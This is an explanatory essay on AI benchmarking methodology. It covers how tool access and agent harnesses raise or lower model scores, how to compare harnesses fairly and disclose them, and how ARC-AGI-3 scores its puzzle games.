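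Grading can also lower scores. After an hour of running commands, an agent may end with a summary of its work and leave the answer unmarked, and a strict answer-extraction program will miss it. Zhou and colleagues normally accept a bare last line or last number as the answer. When they required a boxed or clearly marked answer instead, Qwen's score on the olympiad problems fell by 4 points in OpenCode, 2.5 in ZeroClaw and 1.25 in OpenClaw, and did not change for Direct. The GPQA Diamond scores were the same under both rules, so the grading rule can't explain the table above, but a tester who uses the strict rule could easily mistake a formatting problem for a drop in performance caused by tools.

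Tool results can also make a model more certain without making it right. In Qwen and Gemma, token entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens, often fell after a tool returned its result. This happened in both correct and incorrect attempts. OpenClaw's records on HLE-Verifiable also show several checking steps in a row in both kinds of attempt. To learn whether checking helped, a tester has to read what each check found and what the model did next.

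### Removing the tools from a harness

Zhou and colleagues examined the tools more directly by removing the tool descriptions from two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, and keeping the rest of the loop. They tested Qwen and Kimi on GPQA Diamond and AIME 26. Without the descriptions, average accuracy fell in ZeroClaw for three of the four model-test pairs and rose in OpenCode for three of the four.

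The clearest case is Kimi in OpenCode on AIME 26, with four attempts at each of the thirty problems. Kimi answered correctly on 104 of the 120 attempts with tools and on 116 without them. But with tools it solved every problem at least once, while without them it solved 29 problems on all four attempts and never solved the remaining one.

Which condition is better depends on the use. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer should prefer the condition with 116 correct attempts out of 120. Someone who can check answers easily might care more about the thirtieth problem, although a single problem is very little evidence. The 120 attempts aren't independent, because four attempts at one hard problem tend to fail together, so the gain of 12 may come from only a few problems.

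In this experiment, the researchers removed both the tool descriptions and the related instructions, so Kimi had a shorter, simpler prompt as well as fewer options. OpenCode's tool list covers shell commands, file search, web retrieval and task lists, most of which are useless for a contest problem. ZeroClaw's list includes a weather tool. A cleaner design would keep the instructions and disable the tool calls, or keep a calculator and remove everything else.

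Adding material to the harnesses did not help any more reliably. Loading a library of written procedures, either for mathematics or for general office and programming work, raised average accuracy in only 2 of 16 comparisons. With the mathematics library in ZeroClaw, Kimi opened the main file on every GPQA Diamond attempt, but its accuracy still fell. Letting Qwen keep notes between AIME attempts helped in OpenCode but hurt in the other two harnesses. Qwen scored below the 89.2% it reached without a harness in all nine memory set-ups.

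### The tool-use tax

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment to identify more precisely how tools hurt performance. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the school word problems, with a calculator as the only tool. They also made versions of each problem with distracting text, such as background on the topic or facts about a similar person.

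They moved from ordinary reasoning to full tool use in stages. First they rewrote the prompt in the style of a tool-calling harness but provided no tools. Then they let the model call a calculator that returned nothing useful, and finally one that worked. The last row of the table comes from a separate check, in which the calculator returned the correct answer to the whole problem regardless of what the model typed.

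| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that returns the correct answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

The models scored between 14 and 33 percentage points lower with the working calculator than with reasoning alone. The researchers call the loss from the calling procedure itself the "tool-use tax". Most surprisingly, GPT-4.1-mini did worse than with no tool even when the tool returned the right answer, so at least some of its trouble lay in using the result.

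The overall loss is clear, but how much each cause contributes is less certain. Zhang and colleagues treat the drop to the third row as the overhead of the calling procedure, and the recovery in the fourth as the benefit of calculation. But a model that hands a calculation to the fake calculator gets nothing back, so it lacks a number it needs and that a working tool would have supplied. Part of the drop therefore comes from the fake calculator, and the true overhead is probably smaller than the 28 to 54 points in their breakdown.

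They also present the result as one about distracting text, but their figures suggest that it is broader. On the base problems, which apparently had nothing added, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% by reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator. That gap of 17.8 points is larger than its average gap of 14.1 over all versions, and both Qwen models also had a larger gap on the base problems than on average. Distractions mostly lowered the reasoning-only scores.

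The calculator helped so little because the models could already do the sums. GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 items with the working calculator but not with the useless one, and it also solved 744 of those by reasoning alone. The researchers call this capability overlap. The tool mostly supplied an ability the model already had, while the procedure for using it introduced new ways to fail. The Qwen models most often failed by stopping before they had finished the necessary calculations.

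Harness design is partly responsible for that failure. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program that required another tool step if an error seemed likely when a model tried to finish. Combined with a prompt to reflect after each calculation, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 74.9% on held-out problems. This recovered about three quarters of the loss, though reasoning alone was still better. For GPT-4.1-mini, it recovered only about 5% of the loss.

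These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and developers have since trained models much more heavily on tool use, so a current leading model is unlikely to lose 33 points when given a calculator. But the AlphaDiana results, on newer models, suggest that the problem persists.

### When tools raise a score and when they lower it

The gains and losses can be turned into rates, which makes these results easier to compare. Let T be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without tools. Let g be the share of its failures that tools turn into successes, and l the share of its successes that tools turn into failures. Then:

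change in score = (1 − T) × g − T × l

Let T be the model's score without tools, g the share of its wrong answers that tools correct, and l the share of its right answers that tools turn wrong. Tools raise the score only if g/l is greater than T/(1 − T). A model that scores 50% without tools needs g to be larger than l. At 80%, g must be more than four times l, and at 90%, more than nine times l. The threshold rises because a better model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose.

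The table applies this to five cases. The counts for Zhang and colleagues' tests follow from the accuracies and error shares that they published.

| Model and test | Score without tools (T) | Failures recovered (g) | Successes lost (l) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenClaw, GPQA Diamond | 80.3% | 21% | 23% | −14.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in ZeroClaw, GPQA Diamond | 80.3% | 33% | 11% | −2.5 |
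| Qwen3-4B, word problems | 85.4% | 32% | 45% | −33.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, word problems | 90.7% | 24% | 18% | −14.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 87.1% | 34% | 6% | −0.6 |

With ZeroClaw, Qwen correctly answered a third of the questions it had failed without it, and failed only a ninth of those it had answered correctly. Its score still fell because it had started with many more successes than failures. At the same two rates, a model that started at 50% would have gained 11 points.

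HotpotQA, in the last row, asks questions that require facts from more than one passage. The small change of −0.6 points is the net result of 79 gains and 90 losses among 1,785 items. Every condition gave the model the same passages, so the tools mostly helped it search text it already had instead of replacing its need to recall facts.

Tools should help most when the model starts from a low score and the tools supply something it lacks. Li and colleagues compared several open and proprietary models with and without tools and found that the benefit depended strongly on the task. Questions that rely heavily on retrieval benefited most consistently. The models had more trouble combining several pieces of evidence and translating a mathematical problem faithfully into code. In the extreme case of SimpleQA, a model that knows 8% of the answers would score higher with search even if search corrected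 only one in ten of its failures and made it miss every question it could already answer.

Humanity's Last Exam falls in between, with mixed results. Tools added 7 to 13 points for the four leading models, but Gemma's correct answers on the HLE-Verifiable questions fell from 164 to 140 with OpenCode. Both the leading models and Gemma started far from a perfect score, so the formula alone doesn't explain the difference. Mythos Preview had tools and context management from its own developer, while Gemma was a much smaller model in a general-purpose harness that nobody had tuned for it. In this middle range, how well the model and harness work together probably determines whether tools help.

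A model could avoid many losses by not calling tools it doesn't need, but models are poor at this. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 test environments with easy tasks that need no tool and harder ones that do. Models tended to call tools on both. Yet a simple classifier could tell whether a task needed a tool from the model's internal state just before it began to write. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers used this signal to start the model's reply with a sentence that steered it towards or away from a tool call. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

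Accuracy fell slightly when so many needless calls were cut. It should have risen if those calls did serious harm, so in these environments they mainly wasted time and money. This doesn't contradict the tool-use tax, because the models' prompts still included the tool descriptions and the calling format, which may account for part of the tax.

A designer can also create a benefit from tools by accident, through the choice of questions. Li and colleagues wanted a test that requires tools, so they ran Qwen3-4B without any and kept the 500 hardest questions from each large set. This lowered its tool-free score on HotpotQA from 0.44 to 0. Such filtering saves time and removes questions that any model can answer, but it also means that tools can only raise Qwen3-4B's score on that set or leave it at zero. The model may have failed some of the 500 questions by bad luck and would get them right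 on a second try, with or without a search engine. Similar models will have the same advantage to a lesser degree. A designer can correct for this by running the selected questions again without tools and measuring gains from that second score.

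## Choosing the harness for a test that allows tools

A tester who allows tools also has to choose the harness that connects them to the model. The three main options are to run every model in one common harness (usually a minimal one), to run each model in its developer's native harness, or to run each model in several harnesses. The choice can matter: in the AlphaDiana experiments, a harness lowered one model's score by 14 points on the same questions. Researchers disagree about how much it usually matters, and several careful studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other.

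### One common harness, native harnesses or several

The main argument for a common harness is that it makes models easier to compare. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on tasks such as coordinating several online services, editing video and advising a simulated client. They ran every model in their own harness, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. They criticise two other benchmarks for testing models inside a complete agent stack, because nobody can then attribute the results to the model itself. Their harness also kept the grading material away from the agent and recorded every action, the logs of the services the agent used and the final state of its files. Testers have much less control over such records in a closed commercial product.

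A common harness doesn't need many tools. One popular choice, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Zhang and colleagues' paper on disclosing the harness lists a case in which the company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and success rose from 80% to 100%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides better evidence. In separate runs, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools and the command line from Claude Code. Each time, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual result on 45 hard software repairs.

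However, a common harness may suit some models better than others. For example, mini-SWE-agent never shortens the record of earlier steps. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, with it, 11 of 45 attempts ended because the record outgrew the context window. Most of these attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in other harnesses, so the effect on its score was smaller than one might expect from the count.

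A native harness is the software that customers buy, and its developer can tune it to the model. But it changes constantly, and Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day. Developers also design these products for use with a person. When METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran GPT-5 in Codex, the model often ended by offering further help, although there was no user.

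Testing each model with several harnesses shows whether a result depends on the harness. Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the harness that people will really use if the aim is to predict typical performance, and taking the best score from several harnesses if the aim is to find the most a system can do. The second method costs more, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 1.7 points above the true value. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half.

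### Studies that found large differences

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from the first two levels of GAIA, with three attempts at each question. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest harness, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater has separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing progress. Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out. Starace registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

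The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. These scores leave out attempts that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own software couldn't read. If those attempts count as wrong, the gap is 14 points. Leaving them out makes sense if Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. But the error arose when the model fetched web pages, so the lost attempts may have involved harder questions that needed more browsing. The true gap probably lies between the two figures.

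The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Opus benefited about equally from the two planning harnesses, so either the planning or the tools could explain the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, provides a cleaner comparison because it did clearly worse on Level 1 with planner-then-executor, scoring only 22.6%, than with Planner-Actor-Rater and the same tools.

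Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the differences between models didn't follow that pattern. Opus had the largest gap on Level 2, while GPT-5.5 had gaps of only 4 and 6 points on the two levels. Gaps that small are little evidence that the harness matters, because the best of three scores minus the worst will be above zero even when the harnesses are equally good. Starace also turned off extended reasoning for every model to save money. A harness that forces a model to plan may help more when the model can't reason at length, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

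The older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, in a standard harness called SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in SEAL, so changing the harness made about twice as much difference as changing the model. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the two scores, acknowledge that such evidence is only observational. The figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a vendor. The harnesses differ in many ways, and different teams built them with different amounts of effort. Web access could also have contributed to the gap, since agents can find published fixes for these tasks online.

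*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a general-purpose harness with one designed for the task. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software repair tasks. Only the software result is convincing, because by a simple sign test a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur by chance about one time in seven. On a web-navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

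Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed data from this leaderboard after it had grown to 18 models. On GAIA, two models kept the same order from one harness to another only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After adjusting for the benchmark and the cost of the run, they also found that the harness explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did. Stronger models often cost more, so adjusting for cost also removes part of the difference between models. The result therefore applies to accuracy at a given cost, and doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model for accuracy alone.

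### Studies that found small differences

In February 2026, METR compared two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, with its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

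In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 had done better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger of METR's two harnesses for its model. The result still doesn't show that the harnesses are equal. METR's researcher thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do much better in Codex, although probably not by more than a factor of two.

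Unlike most earlier comparisons, Liu and Han's included repeat runs of the same model in the same harness as a control. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. On the other 445 usable tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

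Their reruns also show how easily a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the 445 tasks. In the second run, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was a significant difference for that run alone. No difference was significant when both runs were combined.

Liu and Han found large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind both other harnesses on the larger set. The likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length, whereas Claude Code does. Reaching the limit ended 34 of the OpenCode attempts, and 33 of them failed. A higher limit raised successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99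 out of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected the benchmark used in the Opus 4.5 example, leaving 642 tasks. It then tested three open models on those tasks in three harnesses, without web access. The table shows the paper's scores, with averages added.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
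|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Average | 94.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 93.9% |

The harness made little difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but changed Inkling's score by 7.5 points. Dan and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the variance in individual results (solved or failed). The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between attempts at the same task.

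### A ranking that reverses

In a hypothetical example of an interaction, two models each attempt the same 500 tasks in both a minimal harness and a fuller one that adds planning and checks.

| | Minimal harness | Fuller harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| Model B | 54% | 70% | 62% |
| Average | 58% | 67% | 62.5% |

The main effect of the model is the difference between the two row averages, which is 1 point in favour of A. The main effect of the harness is the difference between the two column averages, which is 9 points in favour of the fuller harness. The interaction is the difference between the two models' gains from the fuller harness. B gains 16 points and A gains 2, so the interaction is 14 points.

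Model A leads by 8 points in the minimal harness and trails by 6 in the fuller one. The average gap is 1 point and half the interaction is 7, so the two gaps are 1 + 7 and 1 − 7. In any two-by-two test, the ranking reverses when half the interaction is larger than the average gap between the models. A is better on average, but that doesn't help someone who will use only one of the harnesses.

A tester also needs enough tasks to be sure that a reversal is real. If one model solves a task and the other fails it on a quarter of the tasks, each gap between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 tasks and 2.2 with 500. With 100 tasks, leads of 8 and 6 points could both be due to chance.

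Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind. They chose three models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard and ran each one twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each of three harnesses. The simplest harness had no retries or context compression, and the fullest added checks and a way to return to an earlier state. When they compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, the order reversed in six of nine cases. But in three of these, one of the leads was only half a point, or one attempt out of 200, and none of the leads was more than 5 points. Some of these reversals would probably occur even between repeat runs of the same harness. The benefit of the fullest harness is clearer, as it raised the three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points.

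### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the conflict comes from different ways of expressing the same effect. In the invented example, the harness accounts for 62% of the variance between the four scores but only 0.9% of the variance between individual results, which vary far more than averages because each is either a pass or a fail. Dan and colleagues used individual results, so even an 8.5-point difference between the best and worst models' averages comes to only 2.65% of the variance. A share of 0.29% for the harness therefore doesn't rule out a 7.5-point difference for one model. By contrast, the range within one model can make the harness's effect look too large, because studies tend to highlight the most extreme case.

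The size of the harness effect relative to the model effect also depends on which models are tested. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 results, the variance between the models' average scores is about nine times the variance between the harnesses' averages. Without Inkling, the ratio falls to about two, and both variances are small enough to be mostly noise. The next table compares the largest effects in the four studies that report percentages.

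| Study | Models × harnesses | Largest gap between harnesses for one model | Largest gap between models in one harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 28 points (23 if failed requests count as wrong) | 62 points |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 7 × 3 | 14 points | 60 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 7.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 13 points | 5 points |

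Only Zhang and colleagues found that the harness mattered more than the model, and they had deliberately chosen similar models. They limit their claim to such models, which is reasonable because buyers and leaderboard readers often choose between close competitors. Their result does not show that harnesses matter more than models in general.

High scores can also hide harness effects. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% to 98% of the tasks, so a better harness could have raised their scores by only a few percentage points.

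Longer tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or recover from an error, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks. The evidence that length matters is mixed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led by 14 points on the hard tasks but by under 2 points on the easier set. SWE-Bench Pro V2 also has long tasks, but its harness effects were mostly small. Dan and colleagues gave the models a million-token context window, and length probably matters most when a task exceeds the window or the budget.

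The range of scores depends as much on the quality of the weakest harness as on that of the best. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Zhang and colleagues report, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that GPT-5 scored 46% on software repairs in a specialised harness and 12% in the general-purpose one. Such differences may largely reflect a poor connection between the harness and the task. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents ran into an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. METR inspected the tasks on which a product did much worse than METR's own harness, and rescored correct answers that its software had rejected over spaces or line breaks.

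A model could also do better in a harness it was trained on. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without this training varied much less. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, and speculate that Anthropic could train the models and the harness together. So far there is little sign of a large advantage on software tasks. In METR's comparison, Opus 4.5 showed no clear gain from Claude Code. In Liu and Han's, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

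For a strong model in a well-made harness, switching harnesses seems likely to change a coding score by a few points. Some pairings of model and harness can still lose or gain ten points or more, and the tester can't tell which ones will without running them.

### Equal budgets of tokens, time and money

A comparison needs equal limits, but limits on tokens, time and money can favour different harnesses.

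The simplest limit is an equal number of tokens in each harness. METR limited Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens per task in both harnesses and GPT-5 to 16 million. It also had the two products show the agent how many tokens it had left so it could plan. Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving in Claude Code as it approached the limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

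Token limits count against a harness that sends long instructions with every step. Liu and Han found that Claude Code sends 16.6 thousand tokens of instructions and tool descriptions per step, compared with 0.8 thousand for mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 104 steps per hard task in Claude Code, so this text alone came to about 1.7 million tokens. Most of it was cached, meaning that the service had already processed the same text and charged less to reuse it. The vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3% of the ordinary price for cached text, so it cost about as much as 57,000 ordinary tokens. At the 28.7% that the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges, it would cost as much as about 500,000. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in total in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there and the history grew with each one.

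A spending limit suits buyers, but prices change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. Testers should therefore publish the number of cached, uncached and output tokens as well as the cost, so readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

Harnesses with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi. In Starace's study, the cheapest combination on Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro with planner-then-executor, was also the most accurate. It got 86% right at $0.23 per correct answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20 per correct answer.

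Time limits are the hardest to make fair, because the time an agent needs also depends on the servers. On locally run models, Liu and Han usually gave Claude Code twice as long as the other harnesses, because each of its steps took about twice as long on their system. Scores also depend on the rule for unfinished work. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of them passed because the marker accepted the code as it stood. If every unfinished attempt had counted as a failure, Gemini would have scored about 10 points lower.

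When the aim is to measure ability, the tester should set limits high enough that few attempts reach them, and report how many did. METR also plotted each agent's score against the tokens used, counting unfinished attempts as failures at every point. Readers can then see whether a harness leads at every budget or only at a large one. Engineering time needs similar care, since two weeks spent tuning a harness for one model and an afternoon for another will favour the first. (In safety testing, this contributes to the elicitation gap.)

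### What a report must disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a "Harness Card" that describes the harness under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness records), verification, and governance (what the agent may do without permission). For comparing models, they accept either one fixed harness for all the models or a grid of at least two models by two harnesses.

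The card takes little effort to fill in and is worth adopting. It would have made the Opus 4.5 comparison much easier to interpret, for example by showing whether both harnesses had web access. But if two reports use different models in different harnesses, no description can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect too much of the card when they suggest that a reader could compare two cards and locate the cause of a difference in scores. An outsider can't fill in every field for a closed product such as Claude Code, and should give the exact version, dates and settings and mark the rest as unknown.

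A grid can separate the effects, but a two-by-two grid with one run in each cell can't distinguish an interaction from chance. Reporting a rerun beside every harness difference, as Liu and Han recommend, would fix this but require eight runs instead of four. That is a serious expense for some benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. A large leaderboard could reasonably use one common harness, rerun it, and add a second harness only for models whose order is in doubt.

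Some of the other proposals are less useful for now. Zhang and colleagues want testers to report the ratio of harness variance to model variance, which was 7.8 in their own test. The earlier comparison of studies suggests that this ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the tester chooses, and they don't claim their figure holds elsewhere. They also propose measures of behaviour during a task, such as how often an agent recovers from an error within a set number of steps. These measures could help explain why a harness works, but Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate them in their own experiment, so it is too early to require them.

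Here is a sample disclosure for the invented two-model test. It covers the seven headings and adds the repeated scores, costs and lost attempts.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | A leads in the minimal harness and B in the fuller one; no claim about other harnesses |
| Models | A and B, exact dated versions, high reasoning setting, tested 1–9 September 2026 |
| Tasks and marking | 500 software repairs; hidden tests run on the final code in a clean container |
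| Harnesses | Minimal 1.4 and Fuller 3.2; code and prompts public; same settings for both models |
| Execution | Sealed container, four processors, network access to the model only |
| Tools | Minimal: command line. Fuller: command line, file editor, file search |
| Context | 200,000-token window. Minimal: full history, and the attempt ends if it overflows. Fuller: automatic summary at 150,000 tokens |
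| Scheduling | Minimal: one action at a time. Fuller: written plan first, up to three retries after a failed tool call |
| Verification | Minimal: none. Fuller: the model must run the project's visible tests before finishing |
| Observability | All prompts, tool calls and results public; hidden reasoning unavailable |
| Governance | Any command allowed inside the container; no human approval |
| Limits | 8 million tokens and 3 hours per task; agent sees the tokens left; 62 of 4,000 attempts reached a limit, and the marker graded their code as it stood |
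| Scores in two runs | Minimal: A 61.6% and 62.4%, B 54.8% and 53.2%. Fuller: A 63.4% and 64.6%, B 70.6% and 69.4% |
| Cost per solved task | Minimal: A $0.50, B $0.50. Fuller: A $1.50, B $1.20. Prices of 1 September 2026; token counts public |
| Lost attempts | 11 server faults, each repeated once; no tasks left out |
| Tuning | Two days per harness on 50 separate tasks, with equal time for each model |

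## ARC-AGI-3: one model, several test conditions

Switching between well-made harnesses changes a strong model's score by a few points on most coding tests, but it has changed one model's score by more than 35 points on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of puzzle games. The foundation has published its rules and its reasons for them, and OpenAI has challenged the rules with an experiment. The foundation has since tested a newer OpenAI model in two harnesses.

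### The games and the people who tested them

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player looks at the grid, takes one action and sees what changes. The actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. One is a maze in which the player must disarm turrets on the way to a goal tile. In the other, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player must plan these paths so that ghosts hold switches open.

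Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out text, numbers and cultural symbols. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation uses 55 of the hidden games, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their developers' APIs, and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

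To choose the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidates at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game, with a limit of about 20 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report on the benchmark, therefore states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person can. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

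### From actions to a score

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. For each level, the foundation ranks the testers who completed it by their action counts and takes the median as the human baseline, h. If there are two middle values, it takes the higher. An agent that completes the level in a actions earns:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

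An uncompleted level scores zero. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores. Here is an invented game with six levels, whose weights add up to 21.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1.15 |
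| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.5625 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The total is 7.40, and 7.40 / 21 gives a score of 35.2%. The agent got this score despite completing five of the six levels and never needing more than twice the human baseline, so an ARC-AGI-3 score is not the share of levels solved. A second cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 15/21 or 71.4%. This cap would have affected the score only if the agent had been much faster on the first five levels.

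The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and Fox and colleagues also write the formula with a 115% maximum.

The median for a late level includes only people who reached and completed that level, which makes the baseline stricter because it reflects the more successful testers. This helps explain how the average tester could score 48% on a scale where matching the median on every level gives 100%.

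To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly could earn at most 4%. However, an agent that is slow on level 3 may then understand the game, and stopping it there also denies it any score on levels 4 to 6, which carry 71% of the weight.

Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent that can write and run a program could build its own copy of the game, try thousands of moves in it, and then play only the best ones. Allowing code could therefore raise the score greatly even if the model understood the rules no better.

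### The original rule and the evidence for it

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it tested models for the official leaderboard without tools. It used a single prompt to tell the model that it was playing a game and should try to win. Each reply carried over to the next turn, so the model could keep notes in its replies. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

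The foundation wanted to test models as it had tested people, with no preparation for this kind of game. It objected to special harnesses, whether they were built with knowledge of particular public games or with strategies for ARC-AGI-3 in general. To show how little a public score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also decided never to show public-set scores on the official leaderboard.

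The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0.0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models can perceive the grids and play through the existing interface if someone supplies the right strategy, and that success with a specially engineered harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen games.

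The TR87 result supports the first conclusion well but fits the second badly. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to at least one unseen game. The two results show that the harness generalised unevenly. That is a good reason not to judge a harness by a few games, but it doesn't show that harness engineering is useless on new ones.

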